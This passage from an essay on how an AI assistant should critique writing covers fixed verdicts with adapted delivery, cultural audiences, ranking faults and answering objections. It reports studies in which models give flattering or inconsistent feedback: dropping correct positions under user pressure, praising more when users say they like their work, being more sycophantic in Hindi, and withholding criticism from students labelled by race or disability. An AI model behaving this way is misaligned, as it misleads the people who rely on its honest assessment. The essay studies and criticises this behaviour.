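A writer's nationality is evidence about the audience, but it doesn't settle who the audience is. Someone in Delhi who writes "kindly do the needful", a normal phrase in Indian professional English, is probably writing to an Indian colleague, but could be writing to a client in Toronto who has never seen the phrase. That is a fair reason to wonder about the audience, and perhaps to ask. The text and the request usually contain better clues, such as the recipient's address or the currency.

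The case is harder when a writer in Osaka sends an American magazine a story written in English that uses the four-part form. The first two parts follow a woman who repairs umbrellas. The third moves to a boy in a town where it hasn't rained for a year, and the last connects them. The magazine's guidelines ask for a main character who wants something and struggles to get it. An assistant would call the story broken if it applied only the guidelines, or finished if it deferred to the writer's background.

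Under the rule, the assistant makes two separate findings. The first is that the magazine will probably reject the story because it lacks something the magazine asks for. The second is whether the story works in its own form, which depends on whether the boy's drought changes how readers see the umbrellas. The writer can then revise the story or send it elsewhere. A writer from Ohio with the same story and the same magazine in mind should get the same findings.

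The rule's drawback is that it lets influential audiences set the standards. Writers who want American readers will keep hearing what American editors prefer. But if the assistant kept quiet about the guidelines, the writer would learn of the problem from a rejection, or never. The assistant must not assume an American audience when the writer hasn't mentioned one.

Experiments on AI writing tools suggest that this risk is real. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) describes an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote short texts in English, some with autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. When Indians wrote about their favourite food, the tool's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and when they wrote about their favourite festival, it was always Christmas. With suggestions, the two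 groups wrote more alike, mostly because Indians moved towards the Americans' natural style. A simple program could tell Indian from American emails asking for leave 82.9% of the time when people wrote alone, but only 60% of the time when they had suggestions. Indians who wrote about Diwali with suggestions tended to mention sweets and family gatherings but leave out the worship.

*When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) tested five small open models on rewriting Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English to be "more professional". The models removed 71.5% of the politeness markers, for example by changing "Respected sir" to "Hello". The prompts didn't specify a reader, so the models in effect supplied one. Instructions to preserve cultural voice reduced the removals modestly.

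AI drafts don't always pull people's writing towards Western styles. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write to a boss in their own language, once alone, once with a direct AI draft and once with an indirect, apologetic one. The table shows how many more or fewer indirect or apologetic expressions per 100 words they used with each draft than when writing alone.

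| Group | Size of shift with the direct draft | Size of shift with the indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 3.70 | 0.23 |
| American | 0.53 | 4.90 |

Both groups moved most when the draft didn't match their own custom. This is partly to be expected, because people kept most of the draft's wording and so ended up close to it wherever they had started. The result shows that people accept an unfamiliar style when an assistant offers it. But because the researchers chose the drafts that differed most, we can't tell how far an ordinary assistant would move people.

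None of these experiments tested critiques. A critique leaves the rewriting to the author, which may weaken the effect. But an author can ignore a suggestion more easily than a statement that "do the needful" is an error.

### Listing faults and checking them

Once the standard is settled, the assistant can list its findings. It should quote or point to the relevant passage for each one, because an author can't check a finding like "the pacing is uneven" without knowing where the problem is.

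Omissions are the hardest flaws to find. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting important text, and gave the papers to 11 AI review systems. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged its absence.

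The main faults in the charity's summary are also omissions. A critic who only looks for bad sentences may miss them, because each sentence is grammatical and makes sense. It also helps to take each of the funder's questions and look for the answer in the draft.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for working from a list. It reports tests of AI reviewers on 30 astrophysics and machine learning papers containing 357 planted errors. On the astrophysics papers, replacing a one-sentence request for a review with detailed instructions on what to examine raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate from 11.9% to 37.3% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 36.7% to 53.3%. GPT-5.5's rate hardly changed (60.5% and 61.3%), so a strong model may need the list less. The best systems found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning.

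Models may also overlook certain kinds of fault. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compared models' reviews of research papers with human ones. Every model cited poor writing as a weakness less often than human reviewers did, by about 5 to 12 percentage points.

The assistant should then try to prove each finding wrong. If it thinks something is missing, it should search the whole work for it, since *GoodPoint* (2026) found that models overlook existing content, or invent things, more often than human reviewers do. If it thinks two passages contradict each other, it should compare them side by side. The story checker in *Lost in Stories* (2026) compares suspicious passages in pairs to reduce false alarms, then records the quoted text, its position and the reason for each contradiction. If a character's eyes are blue in chapter two and brown in chapter nine, the checker's user can read both passages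 and decide whether this is a mistake or has an explanation, such as contact lenses.

Checking sources outside the text also helps. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test on astrophysics papers, their own reviewing system, which had to fetch and read the cited papers, caught 46.7% of the citation errors, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. An instruction to check may help even without such tools. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), telling two models to verify what they read raised their detection rate from 12.1% to 22.2%, though they still missed more than three-quarters of the errors.

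Zubeldia and colleagues tested faults on clean copies, and for most systems fewer than 10% were false alarms. This is encouraging for claims that a critic can check, such as that a sum is wrong. But the researchers excluded points open to interpretation, which make up much criticism of fiction.

Judging fiction is difficult for AI models even when there is a right answer. In one test, models read short stories and decide whether each has a plot hole. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini was 63% accurate, when guessing would get 50%. The survey of narrative research says that performance on this test drops sharply as stories get longer. Much stronger models have come out since o3-mini, so its score is probably out of date.

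### Ranking faults

A critic that finds many faults can still fail the author by not identifying the main one. Human reviewers in *GoodPoint* made about 6 points per paper, and GPT-5.2 made about 21. Litvak's best system made 512 comments on ten papers, or about 51 each. Most authors won't act on all 51, and they may start with the easiest.

In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) studied whether models find a story's biggest problem. They made three damaged versions of each of 326 short stories: one automatically translated into German and back ten times, which garbled some of the language, one with two neighbouring sentences swapped, and one with a sentence missing. Eight models gave feedback on all 1,304 stories, including the originals. The stories and feedback form a dataset called StoryFeedback.

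The models had instructions to write "The text is perfect as-is" if they saw no problem. Rashkin and colleagues measured how often this praise went to an undamaged story:

*precision = originals called perfect / all stories called perfect*

A quarter of the stories were originals, so a model that used the phrase at random would score about 0.25, and one that never used it for a damaged story would score 1. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest, at 0.52, so almost half of the stories it called perfect were damaged.

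Precision alone can mislead because a model may score well by rarely praising anything. Gemini 1.5 Pro called only 7% of stories perfect. Given its precision, that works out to about 15% of the originals and just under 5% of the damaged stories. GPT-4 had a precision of 0.40 but called 25% of stories perfect, which works out to 40% of the originals and 20% of the damaged ones. An author with a damaged story was about four times as likely to get false approval from GPT-4 as from Gemini. Some of that approval may have been reasonable, since a story can survive the loss of a sentence.

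People then rated 1,920 pieces of the feedback on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored 0.83 for suggestions that would improve the story, 0.76 for fixing its biggest problem, and 0.59 for repairing the planted damage. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.79, 0.70 and 0.50. The models gave plausible advice more reliably than the most important advice. They handled garbled language better than swapped or missing sentences, which again suggests that faults in the wording are easier to spot than gaps in the story.

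The wording of the prompt made a large difference to the models' scores. When prompted to find the one problem in the story, they scored 0.44 for fixing the biggest one. When prompted for a list, with categories such as coherence and clarity named, they scored 0.72. This suggests that an assistant should list faults broadly before choosing among them. It doesn't show that the models could identify the most important fault, because a list is more likely than a single answer to include it.

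These scores have several limitations. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and two of the eight were very weak. The stories averaged only about 60 words. Raters often disagreed about which problem was the biggest, so even a perfect critic couldn't have agreed with them all.

Newer results are mixed. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) had five people with writing or editing experience rate feedback on stories, including much longer ones. For addressing the most critical problem, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 3.61 out of 5, while Gemma 2, an older and smaller model, averaged 4.23. A version of Gemma 2 trained to give better feedback averaged 4.45. So newer models don't always score higher, though the study didn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

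The clearest evidence that a model can rank problems comes from medicine. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model looked for flaws in programs that predict patients' outcomes. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of those, usually in a list of about four problems. But each program had only one planted flaw, and the language model could measure its effect by changing a patient's details and checking how the prediction changed. A critic has no such way to measure how much a dull second chapter weakens a novel.

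Most of this evidence comes from planted flaws, which may be easier to find than real ones. All the review systems tested in *Beyond Imitation* (2026) did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that a model had planted. Stahl and colleagues also found that Gemini did better on damaged stories than on untouched ones, whose problems were subtler.

### The charity's summary, ranked

The cost of a fault is how much it lowers the work's chance of doing its job. Faults can hide each other's cost, however. If the funder rejects any summary that leaves one of its three questions unanswered, answering only one of them gains the charity nothing, and each fault looks harmless on its own. It is better to imagine that the author has repaired everything else:

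*cost of a fault = chance of success with every fault repaired − chance of success with only this fault left*

The assistant can seldom put numbers on this, but it can usually say whether a fault would sink the work, weaken it or hardly matter. For the charity, that gives the following list:

| Rank | Finding | Evidence in the draft | Cost if it stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The activities are missing | "innovative workshops" gives a format but not what happens in it | Probably sinks the application, since the funder can't tell what it would pay for |
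| 2 | There is no measure of success | "lasting skills and confidence" promises a result without a way to check it | Probably sinks the application |
| 3 | The participants are vague | "young people" gives no number or age | May sink the application, but the draft has part of the answer |
| 4 | The partners have no names | "strong partnerships" | Slight, since the funder didn't ask about partners |

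The order of the top three is debatable. The activities come first because the charity can't choose a sensible measure until it has said what the young people will do, but another critic might put the measure first because it may take the longest to work out. Either order is useful, as long as all three rank above the partners.

The assistant considered two other possible faults but left them off the list. The summary doesn't break down the £40,000, which isn't a fault because the funder didn't ask for a breakdown there. It also overuses "innovative", but the word will probably disappear when the charity describes the workshops. The list of strengths has one entry, the budget sentence.

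The verdict is "not ready to submit". The assistant bases it on the worst faults that survived checking, not on an average, because a clear sentence about money doesn't make up for a missing description of the project. It can be fairly confident because the funder's instructions are explicit. With the siege novel, it would have to be more tentative and might conclude only that many readers will probably give up around chapter ten.

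A deadline tonight wouldn't change the verdict on the charity's draft, but it would make it more urgent to add the three facts, which would take two or three plain sentences. The verdict would also be the same whether the author was a nervous volunteer or a director with twenty years of successful applications, because the funder asked both the same questions.

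## Wording the criticism for the person without changing the judgment

The nervous volunteer and the experienced director needn't hear the verdict on the charity's summary in the same words. This suggests a rule: delivery may vary with the recipient, while the verdict, the main findings and their ranking stay fixed. If *J* stands for the three fixed things together, then

*J = judge(work, purpose, audience)*

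*critique = word(J, recipient)*

The assistant considers the audience in the first step, because the audience sets the standard, and considers the recipient only in the second. For the charity, the audience is the funder.

The rule lets an assistant adjust some of the content to suit the person. Main findings are those that could change the verdict or involve a serious weakness in the work, such as the charity's missing activities. The assistant can add or drop minor findings, since a beginner may want three comments and a professional checking proofs may want forty. It can also explain a remedy at greater length to the volunteer than to the director.

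### When softening is the honest signal

One serious objection is that in some settings heavy softening is the honest way to convey criticism. When Marcus Klopfer's British boss "suggested" that he think about something, a British colleague would probably have heard an order. The same colleague might hear "this is not ready" as "this is hopeless". *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025) describes how an American asked whether a report will be ready by five o'clock might say "No", while a Japanese colleague might signal hesitation by saying "It is possible". The Japanese colleague's answer is honest to someone who shares the convention but would mislead someone who doesn't. So an assistant that uses the same plain words with everyone will give some people the wrong idea.

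The objection is right that words don't have the same strength for every reader. But this is a reason to change the words, not the verdict. The thing to hold constant is what the recipient understands:

*what the recipient understands from the critique = J*

Critical feedback works if the reader understands the judgment as intended. Heavy softening is fine for a reader who knows how to interpret it, but even a plain phrase like "not ready" fails if the reader takes it as contempt.

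An assistant seldom knows how a particular reader will take its wording. Klopfer's colleagues could interpret his "few small suggestions", but someone who reads the same phrase from a chatbot can't tell whether it is following British custom or really means the suggestions are small.

There is some evidence that readers can misread the judgment behind a comment. Hansen (2008), in *The Effects of Second Language Status on the Comprehension and Perception*, a master's thesis at Brigham Young University, compared direct, hedged and indirect comments from teachers. The type of comment affected how quickly and how well both native and non-native speakers of English understood it. Non-native speakers were more likely to give an A to papers with hedged comments and a C to papers with indirect ones. The wording seems to have changed how these readers understood the verdict, and it did not always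 make the verdict seem more favorable.

If the charity takes "not ready to submit" as harsher than the assistant meant, someone feels hurt and may rewrite more than necessary, but if it misses the verdict, it loses the grant. It also loses the grant if the volunteer gives up in despair, which is a good reason to say what would make the summary ready. When the assistant is unsure how someone will read the critique, it should probably state the verdict plainly and be gentle in the rest.

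### What an assistant can vary

An assistant can soften the fault itself or the act of mentioning it. "The summary is slightly unclear about the activities" makes the fault sound smaller. "I'm sorry to say that the summary doesn't describe the activities" is polite but still states the fault in full. The second kind of softening is much less likely to change the judgment.

Tenzer and colleagues show how much politeness of the second kind a Japanese email can contain. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 translate five workplace emails from American English into Japanese with three prompts. The first only asked for a translation, the second added that the email was from an American to a Japanese supervisor, and the third also explained Japanese business etiquette. The more informative prompts produced translations with more words that intensify gratitude or regret. Some translations also introduced a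 disagreement by apologizing for the trouble it would cause, which none of the English originals did.

This kind of softening can also change a message's meaning. In one email, an employee asks for two more days on a report because a dashboard is out of date. The translation produced with the etiquette prompt added a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly". Tenzer and colleagues count this as a Japanese way to soften a request, and it may well be, but it also shifts the blame from the dashboard to the employee. An assistant would make a similar mistake if it told the charity "I may have misread this" when it had checked and was sure.

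Formality is the safest thing to vary because it carries almost no information about the work. With the bare prompt, GPT-4.5 kept the supervisor's first name and added a general honorific. With the second prompt it used the family name, and with the third it added the job title. Yet the emails' directness hardly changed. Five emails from one model are a small sample, but they suggest that a message can become much more formal without becoming vaguer. Formality fails when it doesn't suit the relationship. For example, a teenager who shares a first short story may mistake stiff, official prose for a rejection letter.

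The order of a critique can also change. Putting the verdict first helps someone with a deadline tonight, and starting with a real strength may help someone who is anxious. No experiment seems to have settled which order works best, but readers tend to assume that the first fault is the worst. If the assistant starts with the unnamed partners to make the criticism easier for the charity to hear, it has to say that this is the summary's least serious problem.

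Praise should be specific, for the reasons that Hattie and Timperley gave, but that doesn't settle how much of it an author should get. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) proposes to measure whether praise is warranted partly by comparing a contribution with what one would expect from the person:

*Δ(p, u) = V(u) − E(p, u)*

Here *V(u)* is the value of what the person wrote, and *E(p, u)* is the value expected from a person like *p*. This reflects the fact that a competent sonnet is a bigger achievement for a ten-year-old than for a professor of poetry. But it also means that the less a critic expects of someone, the more praise the same work earns. The extra praise recognises progress if the expectation comes from the author's earlier drafts, but it is condescending if the expectation comes from the author's race or nationality. Neither expectation should affect the verdict, because the funder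 won't compare the charity's summary with its previous attempt.

Questions leave the author in charge, and they suit cases where the assistant doesn't know something, such as whether a chapter is slow on purpose. They work badly as hints that something needs to change. If the assistant asks the charity's volunteer "What will happen in the workshops?", the volunteer may answer in the chat and never change the summary. It is clearer to add that the summary needs to include the answer.

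The verdict has the least room to vary. It can come with thanks and reasons, but the critique needs one sentence that, even on its own, tells the author whether to submit. A plain verdict still fails if it overstates the problem, as "unusable" would for a summary that needs two or three more sentences.

### Stated preferences and the user's own style

An assistant could decide how to word its criticism based on what the person asks for, how they write, which language they use, or where they seem to come from.

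A stated preference, such as "be blunt, I have an hour", is the best of the four because it removes most of the guesswork. People may misjudge how much bluntness they can take, but the assistant can adjust when they say so. The preference applies only to the delivery, so a request to "be gentle" should not make the verdict more favorable.

A stated preference can conflict with what the assistant has learned about a culture. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tested how six models choose between the two. In one scenario, an Indian host expects guests to wait before eating, but a guest would like to start while the food is hot. Changing the country shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. The models chose the personal preference more often in Western and Latin American settings, and the cultural norm more often in East Asian, South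 Asian and Middle Eastern ones. If the same pattern holds for critiques, assistants may give less weight to a request for frankness when it seems to come from Seoul than when it seems to come from Sydney.

Borah and colleagues also asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do themselves and what would be socially appropriate. Participants agreed with each other least about scenarios set in their own country, possibly because people see the exceptions at home and know other places mainly by their stereotypes. The models often matched the majority's choice but poorly predicted which scenarios divided people (the best correlation was 0.24). Most of the models were small, and the scenarios allowed only two answers, so the exact figures matter less than the disagreement among people from the same country.

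These scenarios also differ from critiques because someone else may be offended, as a host may be when a guest starts eating early. When an author asks privately for blunt criticism of a manuscript, nobody else is there to offend, so there is little reason for a norm to override the request.

If people don't state a preference, imitating their style may not suit them. A terse message may come from someone who likes terse criticism, but also from someone who is in a hurry or struggling in a second language. Models can also pick up weaknesses in a person's writing. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) had one model translate real Chinese requests into English at different levels of skill, and 34 other models answer a sample of 5,000. The answers didn't repeat the spelling mistakes, but they tended to be poorly organised or limited in vocabulary when the requests were.

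The answers were also less useful. A one-point drop in one aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, was associated with a drop of 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five in answer quality. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. A model assigned these quality scores, and its ratings agreed only moderately with two people's. Still, an assistant that matches a user's style should match only things like length and formality, because a writer with halting English needs a well-organised critique at least as much as anyone else.

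### Writing in a language and playing a native speaker

The language someone writes in is a good reason to reply in that language and follow its forms of politeness. It isn't a reason to change the judgment, but models may change it anyway. *Extending Beacon to Hindi* (2026) extended an English test of sycophancy to Hindi and found that four models were 12 to 16 percentage points more sycophantic in Hindi. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) defines the problem strictly, as a model agreeing with a user in one language but disagreeing or staying neutral in every other. In a critique, this would mean calling a summary "ready to submit" in Hindi but not in any other language.

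Some developers tell a model to answer in English as if it were a native speaker of another language. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) compares this with having the model write in the other language and then translating the answer into English. The study used eight models, twelve languages besides English, and 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family.

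In one question, a boyfriend answers all feedback with "I didn't mean to". When GPT-5.5 wrote in Korean, it suggested saying "I hope you won't hear my feedback as an attack". When it wrote in English as a native Korean speaker, it ended its suggested speech with a warning that "we're not solving anything" if he kept making the feedback about his intentions. Overall, the native-speaker personas used more friendly and positive words, but they gave less concrete advice, paid less attention to the other person's feelings, and helped less with planning what to do.

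Won and Hu also made the models choose between confronting the problem directly, withdrawing, and taking a less direct route such as mediation or compromise.

| Recommended action | Plain English | Written in the other language | English, as a "native speaker" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confront | 34.1% | 28.8% | 32.3% |
| Take a less direct route | 52.0% | 57.6% | 53.4% |
| Withdraw | 13.9% | 13.5% | 14.3% |

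The advice the model gave under the persona was closer to its ordinary English advice than to its advice in the other language. So a developer who wants a critique suited to Korean readers can't assume that telling the model "you are a native Korean speaker" will produce one. Won and Hu stress that neither method shows what real Koreans would advise, because they didn't compare the model's answers with those of actual speakers. The questions also came from an English-language forum.

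The table also shows a risk in the other method, because writing in another language changed what the models recommended as well as how they put it. That may be appropriate for advice about a boyfriend, since the best action could depend on where the couple lives, but it would be a mistake for a grant application that goes to the same British funder whatever language the critique is in. An assistant could avoid this by settling the verdict and findings once, then writing the critique in the user's language. Nobody seems to have tested this on critiques. An assistant that always judges in English may also apply American or British standards to a story meant for readers in Osaka, so it has to consider the audience when it judges, whatever language it judges in.

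### What a label does to feedback

Presumed nationality is the weakest of the four sources because national averages reveal so little about one person. Experiments show what can happen when a model is given other labels. The most detailed, *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026), used 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like landform on Mars is natural.

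OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Meta's Llama 3 commented on each essay in the role of an English teacher. The essay stayed the same each time, and the instructions differed only in one added sentence about the student, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class".

For each label, the researchers found the 20 words that most distinguished the resulting feedback from feedback with a contrasting label, such as "White" or "motivated", or with no label. They then calculated what share of the feedback those words made up, leaving out very common words and words about the essay topics.

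| Label | Some of the typical words | Share with no label | Estimated share with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low achievement | should, spelling, unclear | 10.6% | 13.0% |
| English language learner | spelling, verb, tense | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Learning disability | try, easier, shorter | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Black | great, powerful, systemic | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic | family, English, vocabulary | 1.7% | 3.7% |
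| Asian | respect, academic, polished | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Female | love, empathy, feel | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| Unmotivated | let's, great, interesting | 5.8% | 10.1% |

The researchers chose these words because they were more common with the label, so the increases partly reflect the method. The size of the increases is more informative, as are the words that became rarer. In feedback to students labelled as English learners, the rarer words included "evidence", "argument", "claim" and "reasoning". A typical comment with that label reminded the student to capitalise "I", while a typical comment on the same set of essays without it asked for more specific examples to support a claim. Feedback to students labelled "Hispanic" also included more corrections of English, although the label doesn't indicate how well someone speaks the language.

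Students labelled Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled got more praise and less constructive criticism than their counterparts. Tan and colleagues connect this with feedback withholding, or leaving out substantive criticism because of who the recipient is or seems to be. Only students labelled Black received the word "powerful". Students labelled low achievers instead got brief, disapproving corrections, while those labelled high achievers got more praise and suggestions for developing their ideas.

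Some adaptation was reasonable, since the instructions told the models to address the student's needs and an English learner may well want help with verbs. But the student still has to learn that the letter gives the principal no evidence, and the extra feedback on grammar displaced that point. Under the fixed-judgment rule, the assistant would explain the lack of evidence first, in simple English if necessary, and then help with the verbs.

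The experiment measured vocabulary and didn't count how many of an essay's main faults each critique found. It also didn't ask for a grade, so it can't show whether the verdict changed. There is some evidence that verdicts can change. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) reviews a study by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave the same student writing different scores depending on the student's described race, social class and type of school.

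When Tan and colleagues replaced the labels with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, some of the same language appeared, but the differences were much smaller and less consistent. A user whose name appears on a draft is therefore probably at less risk than a student whose school has connected its records to a feedback tool.

All four models are also old by now, but Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 600 student essays. When told the author's gender, only the GPT and Llama models changed their feedback. Swapping gendered words inside the essays, such as "he" for "she", changed the feedback from all six models, and changed it more when male words became female. Feedback on essays with male cues tended to leave more choice to the student, while feedback on those with female cues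 was more controlling. The study measured how much the meaning of the feedback changed, not whether the feedback got worse. Withholding the label from the judging step is still sensible, but it won't remove every cue, because some are in the work.

### Teachers who hold back criticism

Models learn from text that people wrote, and people do the same thing. Kent Harber, a psychologist at Rutgers University, has studied this "positive feedback bias" since the 1990s. Rutgers' *Are Some Teachers Hurting Students With Too Much Praise?* describes his best-known experiment, in which 113 white teachers from two school districts in the New York area commented on an essay that Harber's team had deliberately written badly. The teachers believed their comments would go to a real student, who they thought was Black, Latino or white. Only the name suggested the student's race or ethnicity, as Rebora (2012)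 reports in *Study: Teachers Judge Work by Minority Students Less Critically*, so a name had a clear effect on the teachers even though it had little on the models.

In *Students' race and teachers' social support affect the positive feedback bias* (Harber et al., 2012), teachers gave more praise and less criticism when they thought the student was Latino. They did the same when they thought the student was Black, but only if the teachers lacked support from colleagues and administrators. In Harber's earlier experiments with university students, the bias appeared in comments on content but not in comments on grammar and spelling. Harber attributes the bias to white critics' worry about seeming prejudiced. Correcting spelling is less likely to look prejudiced than calling an argument weak, because spelling has clear rules.

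*The feedback withholding bias* (Croft and Schmader, 2012) supports this explanation. Participants highlighted good and bad writing in essays supposedly by a white or a minority student. Both students got about the same amount of praise, but participants who wanted to avoid appearing prejudiced and cared less about being unprejudiced for its own sake criticized the minority student less and gave that student higher grades. So a critic can withhold criticism without adding praise, and someone who looks only for excess praise won't notice.

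The resemblance between the teachers and the models doesn't prove that one caused the other. A model has no reputation to protect, and the instruction to address the student's needs may explain part of what Tan and colleagues found.

### One judgment in three deliveries

The charity's summary can show how the rule works in practice. The verdict is that it isn't ready to submit. The main faults, in order, are that it doesn't describe the activities, gives no measure of success, and is vague about the participants. The unnamed partners are a minor fault, and the sentence about money is a strength. For a director who has asked for plain speaking, the assistant could write:

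> This isn't ready to submit. The funder can't tell what happens in the workshops, how you'll measure the result, or who will take part. Those gaps need fixing in that order. Naming the partners would help a little. The sentence with the sum and the time period is worth keeping.

For a volunteer who has asked it to be gentle:

> Thank you for sharing this. The sentence with the sum and the period is exact, and I'd leave it as it is. I'm sorry to say that the summary isn't ready to submit, because it doesn't yet answer the funder's three questions. The most important is what the young people will do in the workshops, followed by how you'll know whether the project worked, and then how many people will take part and how old they are. You could also name the partners, but that matters much less.

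And for a colleague who has asked about the same English summary in formal Japanese:

> 概要を拝見しました。金額と期間を記した一文は明確ですので、そのままでよいと存じます。恐縮ですが、現在の内容では、まだ提出できる段階ではありません。最も重要なのは、ワークショップの具体的な活動内容が書かれていない点です。次に、成果の測定方法が示されていません。三つ目に、参加者の人数と年齢が不明です。この三点を加えてからご提出ください。連携先の名称も加えるとよりよくなりますが、優先度は低いです。

In English, this is roughly: "I have read the summary. The sentence giving the sum and the period is clear, so I think it can stay as it is. I am sorry to say this, but with its present content the summary is not yet ready to submit. Most importantly, it does not describe the specific workshop activities. Second, it does not show how you will measure the results. Third, the number and ages of the participants are unclear. Please submit it after adding these three points. Adding the partners' names would also improve it, but that is a low priority."

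To check the three versions, one can put the summary aside and ask what each reader would learn from the critique alone.

| What the reader needs to learn | Plain | Gentle | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to submit now | "Don't submit this yet" | "isn't ready to submit" | まだ提出できる段階ではありません ("not yet at a stage where you can submit it") |
| What to fix first | What happens in the workshops | What the young people will do | 具体的な活動内容 ("the specific activities") |
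| How the main faults rank | "in that order" | "most important", "after that", "then" | 最も重要 ("most important"), 次に ("next"), 三つ目 ("third") |
| What matters least | Partners, "would help a little" | Partners, "matters much less" | Partners, 優先度は低い ("low priority") |
| What to keep | The sum and the period | The sum and the period | The sum and the period |

All three critiques should lead their readers to hold the summary back and start with the workshops. We can't fully confirm this from the gloss of the Japanese version, because 恐縮ですが is a polite formula that sounds more like a real apology when translated into English. For each critique, a better judge would be one of its own readers who hasn't seen the other versions.

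A fourth version might read, "With a little more detail about the workshops, this will be a very strong application." It is as friendly as the gentle version and mentions the most important fault, but a volunteer with a deadline tonight could reasonably add half a sentence about nature walks and submit the summary without a measure of success. In Japanese, the assistant might write もう少しご検討いただけますと幸いです, "I would be grateful if you could give it a little more thought." That may be a clear no from a manager the reader knows well, but from an assistant it could just as easily mean that the summary needs a final polish.

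## Responding when the user objects or asks for a different tone

After the first critique, the charity's volunteer may dispute a finding, ask for brutal honesty, ask only for encouragement, or come back with a new draft. The verdict and main findings depend on the work, its purpose and its audience, so they should change only if the volunteer changes one of these or shows that the assistant made a mistake.

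### Disputed findings

Objections that sound alike can call for different answers:

| The volunteer writes | What the assistant learns | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| "The funder now asks about measuring results on a separate form." | The audience wants something different | Drop that finding and reconsider the verdict |
| "The second sentence does say what happens in the workshops." | Where to look again | Reread the sentence and admit any mistake |
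| "All our members are 11 to 16, so the age is obvious." | A fact that the funder can't see | Keep the finding and suggest adding the fact |
| "We spent weeks on this." | How much effort went in | Acknowledge the effort and keep the finding |
| "I still think you're wrong." | Nothing new | Keep the finding and leave the decision to the volunteer |

Even an objection without a reason is weak evidence when it first comes up, because authors know their work and probably dispute wrong findings more often than right ones. Suppose that 10% of an assistant's findings are wrong, and that authors dispute 80% of the wrong ones and 40% of the right ones. The chance that a disputed finding is wrong is then

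*(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 0.18*

The author's objection makes it nearly twice as likely that the finding is wrong, so the assistant should check the passage again, but the finding is still probably right. A repeated objection is almost no further evidence, because an author who disputed the finding once will probably dispute it again whether or not it is right.

Some objections succeed. *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (2025) reports that 137 of 185 student appeals led to a changed grade. Students chose which grades to appeal, and language models helped review the appeals, so we can't tell how many of the changes the students deserved. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that when authors replied to reviewers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, evidence-backed clarifications were more likely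 to raise a paper's score than vague defences.

AI critics often back down without such evidence. Naveed and Fain tested the four personas they later gave to email writers on factual questions, repeatedly pushing each one towards a wrong or alternative answer. The objective persona ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, the default model with 59.6%, the soft-sycophantic persona with 44.7% and the hard-sycophantic one with 8.7%. All four scored between 53% and 55% on a general-knowledge test without pressure, so the gap seems to come from how they handled the pressure. The hard-sycophantic persona changed its answer within the first two turns in 86% of conversations.

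The objective persona was instructed to keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. An assistant giving a critique needs a similar rule, but it should expect to change its mind more often. The factual questions had known answers, whereas in a critique the user knows things the assistant doesn't, such as whether the siege chapters are slow on purpose.

Naveed and Fain also tested feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems, though only in single exchanges. When the user said they really liked the piece, feedback was more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that weren't ties for the default model and 65.2% for the objective persona, where 50% would mean no effect. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested AI referees on real research papers. The referees raised their scores by about half a point out of ten after a confident rebuttal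 with no new evidence. AI reviewers in *ReviewerToo* (2025) also performed worse after rebuttals, possibly because they deferred too much to authors.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of longer conversations. One AI plays a user who sends five messages and adapts its pressure to the replies, and another AI judges the whole conversation. On average, eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, abandoned a supported position under pressure in 33% of the 390 conversations testing for sycophancy. Of the sycophantic failures the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, so a sound first critique is little guarantee that the assistant's later replies will be sound.

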